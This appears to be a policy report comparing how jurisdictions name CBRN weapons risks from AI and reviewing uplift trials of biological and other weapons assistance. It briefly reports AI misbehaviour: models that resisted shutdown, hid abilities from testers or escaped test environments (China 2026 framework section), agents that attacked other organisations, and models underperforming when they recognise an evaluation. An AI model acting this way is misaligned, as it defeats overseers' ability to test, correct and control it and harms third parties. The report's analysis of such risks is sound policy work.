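The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where it meets with the companies and which is meant to make them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce has discussed regular forecasts for the specified systemic risks. The AI Office could use these forecasts to estimate when a model with more dangerous biological abilities will appear and prepare tests in time. But the forecasts would be hard to compare because one company's second risk tier may correspond to another's third.

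### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough staff to use its powers well. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the office's evaluation unit at 36 people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

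A Commission official replied with larger figures. The AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement work, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

The criticism largely stands despite the official's figures, because the two teams closest to this work are each about as small as the critics said. The Code's drafters expected the safety rules to cover at most 15 companies. With that many, the safety team would have two or three people per company, and they would have to cover cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control as well as CBRN.

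Besides its contractors, the AI Office has help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and from the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, who advises it on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People who work with AI developers can also report possible violations in confidence, which could be especially useful for CBRN because so much of the evidence is secret.

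Some critics are more worried about how the Commission uses its powers. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies report, including their test results. The Commission also faces pressure to be less strict. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

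Touzet wanted the AI Office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. SaferAI has an interest in this work as a member of the CBRN consortium, but the concern is reasonable. The Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for details after their agents had attacked other organisations, and waiting for a comparable incident with a biological weapon could lead to many deaths.

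## Which other countries name the same harms?

China did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but its main AI safety framework names nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. South Korea, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and Australia signed it, but their general AI laws and guidelines mostly leave these weapons out. In the United States, California's law on frontier AI names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

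| Text | Weapons named | Other harms named | Binding? | What follows if a model poses the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles | Many, from discrimination to loss of control | No | Developers should keep weapons data out of training |
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | None | Political content, discrimination, unfair business practices | Yes | Nothing specific to weapons, but many providers must pass a security assessment before release |
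| South Korea: AI Basic Act, in force 2026 | None | Harm to life, safety and basic rights | Yes | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act, 2025 | None | Crime, data leaks, copyright infringement | Yes, without penalties | The government investigates and gives advice |
| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business, 2024 | All four, through the Hiroshima Code of Conduct | The rest of the G7 list | No | Developers of advanced models should test for the risk |
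| Singapore: framework for AI agents, 2026 | None | Mistaken, unauthorised or biased actions, data breaches, disruption of other systems | No | Nothing specific to weapons |
| India: AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | None | Malicious use, bias, loss of control, threats to national security | No | Nothing specific to weapons |
| Canada: code for generative AI, 2023 | None | Deception, bias, harm to health and privacy | No | Signatories assess and reduce malicious use in general |
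| Australia: Guidance for AI Adoption, 2025 | None | Harm to people affected by a system | No | Nothing specific to weapons |
| California: SB 53, in force 2026 | All four | Cyberattack and other crimes by a model, loss of control | Yes | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it |

All of these countries ban chemical and biological weapons under other laws, so building one with a chatbot's help is illegal even where the table has a blank. A blank means only that the AI text has no provision for developers to look for that particular danger.

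### Where did China's wording come from?

TC260, the national committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, produced the country's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework lists chemical and biological weapons under "real-world risks", in an item on the "misuse of dual-use items and technologies" that also covers cyber weapons. Terrorism and ordinary crime have a separate item, and loss of control is under ethical risks, next to discrimination and changes in the social order.

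Much of the item closely follows President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which came out ten months earlier.

| | Biden's order | TC260's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | "security, national economic security, national public health or safety" | "national security, economic security, and public health security" |
| Who gets help | "non-experts" | "non-experts" |
| What they could do | "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" | "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" |
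| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles |
| Next example | Cyberattacks through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | Cyberattacks through "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |

Both texts also describe the victims of those cyberattacks as "a wide range of potential targets". The English version of the framework is TC260's own translation, and the translator may have borrowed some American phrases that are less obvious in the Chinese. But a translator would not have chosen the same three kinds of security, the same four activities and the same second example, in the same order, so TC260's drafters almost certainly worked from the American definition or from something that repeated it.

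The verb "synthesise" fits nerve agents but not missiles. The drafters seem to have changed the list of weapons without changing the verbs.

TC260's new list comes from arms control. China has had separate export rules for missiles and missile technology since 2002, and its Export Control Law of 2020 gives particular attention to goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which China voted for in 2004, also covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, but not radiological weapons. The list is much closer to the resolution than to CBRN.

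The item's heading also has a Chinese precedent in the title of China's 2005 rules on import and export licences for "dual-use items and technologies". Biden's order applied the term "dual-use" to AI models, while the Chinese phrase covers goods and know-how of every kind.

TC260's remedies follow the same tradition:

- Developers should exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training.
- Companies that provide models abroad should comply with export controls.
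- Companies should get better at tracing the "end use" of AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction.
- They should also remove features that people might abuse.

Tracing end use means checking who is buying a product and why, as chemical exporters do. This can work for an AI model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the company can see requests. It works very badly for open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, and Chinese companies release many of these.

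TC260 is more critical of export controls when other countries use them. Elsewhere in the framework, it lists "technology barriers and export restrictions" by "certain countries" as a risk to the AI supply chain.

China took its description of the danger from American AI policy, then classified and treated it according to its own export-control practice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) claims that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" to China's about catastrophic risks, but the similar conclusions about these weapons were not reached independently.

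Chinese officials may have thought seriously about the danger even though they borrowed the wording. A drafter who already worried about proliferation could have found the American sentence convenient, and the change from radiological weapons to missiles suggests that somebody read it with care.

### What changed in the 2025 version?

TC260 published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, and it covers the weapons more fully. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the new heading as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge spreads beyond the people who guard it, rather than that operators lose control of an AI system.

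| | September 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse a model | "Non-experts" | Extremists and terrorists |
| Where the danger comes from | "Improper use or abuse" | Broad training data, together with tools that look up documents |
| What they could do with the weapons | Design, synthesise, acquire, use | Design, manufacture, synthesise, use |
| What is at stake | National, economic and public health security | "Existing control regimes", and peace and security in all regions |

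The 2025 rows draw on passages quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. These passages bring the item closer to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers expressed concern about "non-state actors" and cited the weapons treaties, and further from Biden's order, which Trump had revoked by then. There is no sign that TC260 copied the Seoul text. Resolution 1540 also deals with terrorists, so both sets of drafters could have started from it.

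TC260 now explains how a model becomes dangerous. It acknowledges that developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

TC260 now names retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents while it is answering, as part of the danger. But one of the main countermeasures in version 2.0 is still to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, in the same words as in 2024. That may reduce the weapons information a model learns, but it can't remove the ordinary chemistry and biology on which weapons also depend. It also does nothing about retrieval, since a model trained without any papers on nerve agents could still find one and explain it.

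Version 2.0 also introduced five risk levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, Europe's standards expert in China. The level depends on how intelligent a system is, and on where and how widely people use it. No level corresponds to a particular amount of help with a weapon, so these are not capability thresholds of the kind that companies promised at Seoul.

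TC260 asked for help in turning the grades into a formal standard within ten days, and a draft followed, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (July 2026). The draft grades the security risks of AI applications, which suits a medical chatbot or a hiring tool because each has one main use. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose knowledge of pathogens is the same whether a school or a terrorist is using it.

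### The 2026 version and its new emphasis

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes it as keeping the same basic structure of risks, technical responses and wider governance. The preface concentrates on AI agents, automated cyberattacks and models that improve themselves. Agents and robots now have their own sections in the list of risks.

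TC260 gives examples of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also added a commitment to study common rules for "catastrophic risks" from AI.

Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), attributed the new emphasis to the shift from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks. Weapons misuse is mainly a danger of the older question-answering models, but the incidents that worried officials in China and Europe in 2026 involved agents.

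Wen also explained that the framework is guidance, not compulsory law, but that regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise companies. A Chinese developer that ignored the advice on weapons data would not violate a binding rule in the framework, but it might face questions from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that guided the drafting.

### China's binding rules put political content first

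The Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures of August 2023 do bind companies. Providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. According to Zhang and colleagues, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in business, respects individual rights, and is reasonably transparent and reliable. These requirements do not cover help with weapons.

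A national standard from April 2025 puts the Interim Measures into practice with 31 categories of risk, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The standard is recommended, not mandatory. *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, found that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and not with emerging frontier risks.

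China's priorities are nearly the reverse of the EU Code's. The developer of a Chinese chatbot must satisfy officials about its political content before release, but can largely decide for itself whether to check if the chatbot can help with a pathogen. The Code requires its signatories to assess CBRN risks and has no rule on political loyalty.

Sheehan and Singer explain that China's binding AI rules have been driven mainly by the desire to control politically sensitive content. Privacy, discrimination and jobs have mattered less, and they do not expect that to change. The Communist Party fears losing control of information. It also wants AI to lift a weak economy, and currently gives development more weight than risk. TC260 lists "prioritize the innovative development of AI" among its principles.

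The rules produced by this order of priorities could also help control the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues argue that a government that already registers models, demands tests before release and sets numerical pass marks has most of the tools it would need. They propose that regulators add compulsory tests for catastrophic risks and require each frontier developer to keep a safety framework like those promised at Seoul.

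The proposal would attach the new duties to China's emergency management system. In February 2025, the government listed AI security in its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese emergency law has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Safety frameworks fit the first two, since a company would set its thresholds in advance and then test whether a model was approaching them.

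This idea is shrewd because it asks officials to extend something they already believe in, but it is still only a proposal. TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI, issued in September 2025, already use the four phases and call on providers to prepare before an emergency and monitor continuously. But they are only guidelines, and Zhang and colleagues consider China's measures for preparing in advance underdeveloped.

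### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a template for developers to adopt. It is the Chinese document closest to a Western safety framework. It sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. A model that approaches the yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. Crossing the red line may lead to limits on the model's further development or release.

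One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Zhang and colleagues report that the laboratory measures this partly with two sets of questions: WMDP-Bio, which covers knowledge that could help with biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. The framework also has thresholds for cyberattacks and loss of control.

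The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models against its own red and yellow lines in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line in any of the seven areas examined, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. For biology and chemistry, however, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. Many had extensive dual-use scientific knowledge and poor safeguards.

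"Could not rule out" is necessarily a weak finding, because knowledge tests don't show whether a novice could do the practical work. OpenAI has sometimes treated the same kind of uncertainty as a reason for stricter safeguards.

Western influence is much easier to see here than in TC260's framework, because both sets of questions come from American researchers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that China had previously engaged little with CBRN proliferation as an AI risk, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the laboratory's findings as a sign of convergence with American and British testing.

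By then, Chinese and Western experts were also writing together. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge for the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by the Cyberspace Administration of China. They warned of misuse in "CBRN and missile domains", a phrase that combines the Western and Chinese lists of harms.

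Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) published a collection of papers on AI misuse by terrorists and criminal groups. It had discussed the subject in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group. Such meetings allow ideas about chemical and biological weapons to pass between countries whose governments do not sign the same statements.

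### What have Chinese companies promised?

Most Chinese developers did not sign the Company Commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called a substantial limitation. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a Chinese alternative, the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments" of a state-backed industry alliance.

They promised to assess the safety of their models before release, test them throughout their life cycle, use red-teaming and fix weaknesses promptly. These commitments brought in large developers that had stayed out of the Seoul agreement. But the passages that Zhang and colleagues quote don't include the thresholds or the promise to stop that companies had agreed to at Seoul.

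A new version of the alliance's commitments came out in July 2025, and five more companies signed. The new text covers the "abuse of AI systems in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues see this as "a possible nod" to catastrophic misuse. The phrase supports little more than that, because a company could apply it to biology or to deepfakes.

DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack, without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues do not mention any biological tests by the company.

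Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, went further when three of its staff worked with Concordia AI on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026). This may be the closest the company has come to the document it promised at Seoul, and the subject suits a developer that releases its models openly. TC260 had acknowledged in 2025 that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but its only answer was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer found that answer unsatisfying.

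Chinese officials have also started to pay more attention to biology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the country's AI regulator flagged the risks of combining AI with biology, along with loss of control, in September 2026. In October, experts were circulating non-binding drafts of an AI law, and China had introduced new export controls on AI. Concordia did not expect the controls to end the release of open-weight models. The controls are relevant because TC260 treated the weapons problem as an export control issue in 2024.

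### South Korea requires an assessment but names no weapon

South Korea co-hosted the summit at which ministers named chemical and biological weapons as an AI risk, but its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, does not mention them. The Act does list the safe operation of nuclear facilities as a "high-impact" use of AI, along with uses such as health care, hiring and loans.

Article 32 requires developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for dealing with safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as Biden's order and ten times the EU's figure.

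This is similar to the EU's position before the Code of Practice. A binding law requires developers to deal with risks, but the list of risks has to come from elsewhere. The EU Act at least mentions biological risks in recital 110, while the Korean law has no such passage. A Korean company that left biological weapons out of its risk assessment would only have to argue that the assessment was reasonable.

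The Act's penalties are mild. The ministry can order a company to correct a breach or suspend the activity, and a company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. For a large developer, the order would matter far more than the fine. The Korean company Naver already mentions biochemical weapons in its own framework, although the Act does not require it to.

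### Japan kept the G7 list out of its law

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and gave the Hiroshima process its name, but it did not put the G7's list into law. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 mentions crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as examples of what can go wrong. The act gives companies a duty to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties. When AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and give advice.

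Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, first published in April 2024, call for developers of advanced systems to follow the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which lists CBRN risks. Both the guidelines and the code are voluntary.

The Act's purpose, as its title indicates, is to promote AI, which explains much of this choice. The government was worried that the country was falling behind in using AI, and the drafters relied on existing laws for most harms.

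### Singapore and India start from harms closer to home

Singapore writes guidance for companies that want to use AI safely. Its framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, covers mistaken actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. A bank or port faces these risks when it gives an agent access to its records. The list omits chemical and biological misuse, which makes sense for that audience because a business that only uses another company's model has little control over that model's virology capabilities. This leaves the matter to the developer, who is usually in another country.

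India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, written by a government committee, list malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risk, loss of control and threats to national security, but do not single out CBRN weapons. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The committee advised against a new AI law for now and recommended judging risks by evidence of actual harm in India, with particular attention to harms to vulnerable groups, such as deepfakes of women.

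There is a decent case for India putting AI-generated fakes ahead of chemical and biological misuse. The country has many languages, hundreds of millions of new users and courts that already deal with AI-generated abuse. As far as is known, nobody there has used a chatbot to build a nerve agent. A government with few technical staff may do more good by working on the fakes.

But the committee did not apply its own test consistently, because it included loss of control, for which there was also hardly any Indian evidence. If an unproven danger can be listed because it would be so grave, the case for listing biological weapons is at least as strong, and India had accepted that when it signed the Ministerial Statement.

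### Canada and Australia still rely on voluntary texts

Canada published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, a month before the G7 published its own. Signatories agree to assess foreseeable harm, including from malicious use. The government's main example is deception through realistic video or imitated voices, and its other concerns include bias, health, safety and privacy. A planned AI law would have gone further, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

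Cohere was one of the first to sign the Canadian code, which may help explain its unusual safety framework. The code covers malicious use in general and doesn't mention weapons. The Canadian government later signed the Ministerial Statement, which names chemical and biological weapons, but Cohere's framework is much closer to the code.

Australia considered compulsory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in 2024, but chose in its National AI Plan of December 2025 to rely on existing laws instead. Its Guidance for AI Adoption advises organisations to decide who is accountable, understand the effects of their systems, manage risks, share information, test and monitor, and keep people in control. These practices are not specific to weapons risks, though all of them could apply.

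Australia is strict about these weapons. Since 1985 it has chaired the Australia Group, in which more than 40 governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. But it handles proliferation and business use of AI in separate parts of government, and the Australian guidance does not connect the two. China connected them by putting AI under the heading of dual-use technology.

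### How do American state laws compare with the EU's?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The incident must also be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The law includes a test of uplift, since it excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The EU Code is broader. It covers accidents, the acquisition of materials and any significant lowering of barriers, and it sets no minimum number of victims. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but it cannot order a dangerous model off the market as the European Commission can. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect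 in January 2027, requires developers to "describe in detail" how they test for catastrophic risk from misuse or loss of control, as Zhang and colleagues report, and to tell the state about safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither California nor the EU specifies how much help a model may give before its developer must withhold it.

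## Did evidence of danger put these weapons on so many lists?

Governments first listed CBRN weapons as an AI risk without evidence from uplift studies, which test whether AI models help would-be attackers more than the internet does. The White House, the G7 and the EU's negotiators had all named the weapons by December 2023, and the first two uplift trials came out in January 2024. Neither found statistically significant uplift, but governments kept adding the weapons to new texts. The evidence on biology became much stronger in 2025. Evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons is still thin.

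### Lists first, trials later

| Date | Text and weapons named | Public evidence on uplift at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments: biological, chemical, radiological | Demonstrations that models could give dangerous information, with no comparison to the internet |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct: all four | No change |
| December 2023 | Draft of the EU's recital 110: all four | No change |
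| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement: chemical and biological | Two trials on biology, neither with a significant result |
| September 2024 | China's AI Safety Governance Framework: nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles | No major change |
| November 2024 | First draft of the Code of Practice: all four | No major change |
| July 2025 | Final Code of Practice: all four | A model had beaten 94% of experts on a virology test, and a small company trial had found substantial uplift |
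| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect: all four | More companies had tightened safeguards because they could not rule out the danger |

Officials in 2023 could draw on demonstrations. Testers had got GPT-4 to share information about creating biological threats, according to OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), and Anthropic had reported similar findings about its own models. In a classroom exercise, people without scientific training obtained sensitive information from chatbots. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exercise had no comparison group without chatbots.

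There was an early warning about chemistry too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments commissioned at Bletchley, describes how researchers easily changed a tool designed to make molecules less toxic so that it made them more toxic.

These were good reasons to investigate, but a search engine or library might have supplied the same information, so nobody could tell how much the models added.

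### The trials of January 2024

RAND, a US research organisation, ran the first trial, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen small groups played attackers planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had a language model. The plans did not differ significantly in viability. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value as 0.64, which means a gap at least as large would appear about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. The models dated from the summer of 2023.

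OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. It randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants with GPT-4 did not work any faster. Dangerous information was also easier to find online than OpenAI had expected.

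Neither trial showed that the models were harmless. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial of 100 participants could have detected only a very large effect, and RAND's trial was smaller. Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the findings "should not be considered conclusive". Graders in both trials also judged written work, so the results could not show whether anyone could carry out the plans.

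A minister who read both studies before the Seoul summit could reasonably have concluded that current models added little and that better ones might add more. The Ministerial Statement is consistent with that view, since it says only that such capabilities "could" pose severe risks.

### Expert-level models and novice users

By 2025 the models could supply much more knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, and OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts who took it, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports scores of about 52% for leading models and about 22% for experts.

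Such a test can show that a model has specialised knowledge, but not whether a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or have the skill to follow a correct one.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this by giving novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. The company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio recruited ten people without scientific backgrounds for the written questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience for the longer tasks. Novices who could use several leading models were 4.16 times more accurate than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

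Novices with models also outscored experts without them on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests the novices did not get the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

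The study had few participants, and they knew whether they had access to a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Some could also find answers to two of the question sets online. These problems make the exact figure uncertain but are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference across so many kinds of problem. However, the study did not test whether anyone could do the work by hand.

### What happened in a real laboratory?

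Laboratory trials are much harder to run. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reported a small pilot with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and noted that earlier studies had mostly tested hypothetical plans or written protocols.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger trial, which recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The organisers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use leading AI models as well, with the models' safety filters switched off. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

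Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The groups didn't differ significantly on any single task either. But the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made success less likely, or more than twice as likely.

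The trial could not narrow this down because so few people finished. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is fairly good evidence against a dramatic effect on ordinary novices, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

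The study is also weak evidence about what determined attackers could do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues caution that better models, more skilled users or additional tools could change the result, so it is not a worst-case estimate.

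This trial and the one on computer tasks used models from about the same period, so the difference between their results probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws the same contrast between digital and physical work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials with novices could leave out the people AI helps most.

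### What is known about the other three parts of CBRN?

Nearly all this evidence is about biology. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluations of chemical risk have received less attention. Judging by its contents page, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's account of how it tested the model, has about one page on chemical evaluations and nine on biological ones.

Amazon and Nemesys Insights, a consultancy that works on CBRN threats, ran one of the few studies to cover all four CBRN categories. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with little training in the relevant science and gave them fictional attacks to plan. Some had only the internet, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with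 the model.

The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the model significantly improved some aspect of a plan by at least 10% of the scoring scale. The model had to do this both for people starting from nothing and for people revising a plan.

| Part of CBRN | Share of model help rated expert-level | Material uplift? | Other public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No, though revised plans came close on practical matters outside the science | Some tests, few trials |
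| Biological | 19% | No | Many tests and several trials |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes, before Amazon added safeguards | Very little |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | Very little |

The radiological result fits poorly with most of the lists. This study found material uplift only for radiological weapons, which ministers at Seoul had left off their list and OpenAI had moved off its main list in 2025. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, a second round of tests no longer showed uplift above the threshold.

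One study of written plans is not enough to change the usual priorities. An attacker with a better plan would still need radioactive material, and a biological attack could kill far more people. But the result shows that a company cannot test a model only for biology and assume the other risks are smaller.

Expert-sounding advice is a poor measure of uplift. In the chemical results, experts rated the model's help highly in 69% of cases, yet the scientific quality of the plans did not materially improve. People may have found equally good information elsewhere or failed to use what the model told them.

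The result labelled "nuclear" comes from a scenario about smuggling nuclear material, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a model could help someone design a bomb. Governments may have better evidence, but much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

Even specialists in arms control have mostly discussed a different nuclear problem from the one in the Code of Practice. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan et al., 2025) collects briefings for the EU and its member states. Its chapter on nuclear weapons is about states using AI in the command and control of their arsenals, where an error could cause a war.

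### What did the companies announce?

In 2025, three companies tightened their safeguards after testing new models, according to Bengio and colleagues:

- **Anthropic** released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard because it could not rule out that the model had reached a CBRN threshold.
- **OpenAI** treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as having "High" capability. It called this a precaution and said that it lacked "definitive evidence".
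- **Google DeepMind** reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk, and added safeguards.

Anthropic also found, in its own trial, that models without safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind had few participants, sometimes only eight to ten.

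These announcements deserve some weight, because strict safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, which gives a company little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product. But "we cannot rule it out" partly reflects the limits of the tests. Once a model gets top marks on every available test, those tests can no longer show that it is safe, whether or not it could help anyone make a weapon in practice.

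Anthropic's later statements were firmer. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known chemical or biological weapon. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, it put that model at the same level.

Anthropic has been less sure about new weapons, where the threshold is whether a model could replace rare experts. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

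Outsiders have trouble checking such judgments. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model may recognise an uplift trial and perform worse than it could. A low score may then reflect a flawed test.

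All these announcements came too late to explain why the weapons were on the lists. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 came about two months before the final Code, but CBRN had been on the Code's main list since the first draft. The announcements may have made it harder to argue for removing CBRN from the list.

### Do the models add enough to matter?

In its 2024 comments on the first draft of the EU Code of Practice, CDT Europe argued that there was "a lack of clear evidence" that current or imminent models posed a "significant marginal risk" in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domain. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing technologies already make possible. CDT Europe cited an academic survey and a US government report in support. It worried that companies with limited resources would devote them to speculative dangers and neglect harms already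 happening.

This accurately described the published evidence in 2024. The two main trials had found no significant uplift, and there was even less evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

One reply is that precaution can justify acting before the evidence is conclusive. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, so even a small chance of a very deadly attack can justify a lot of work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

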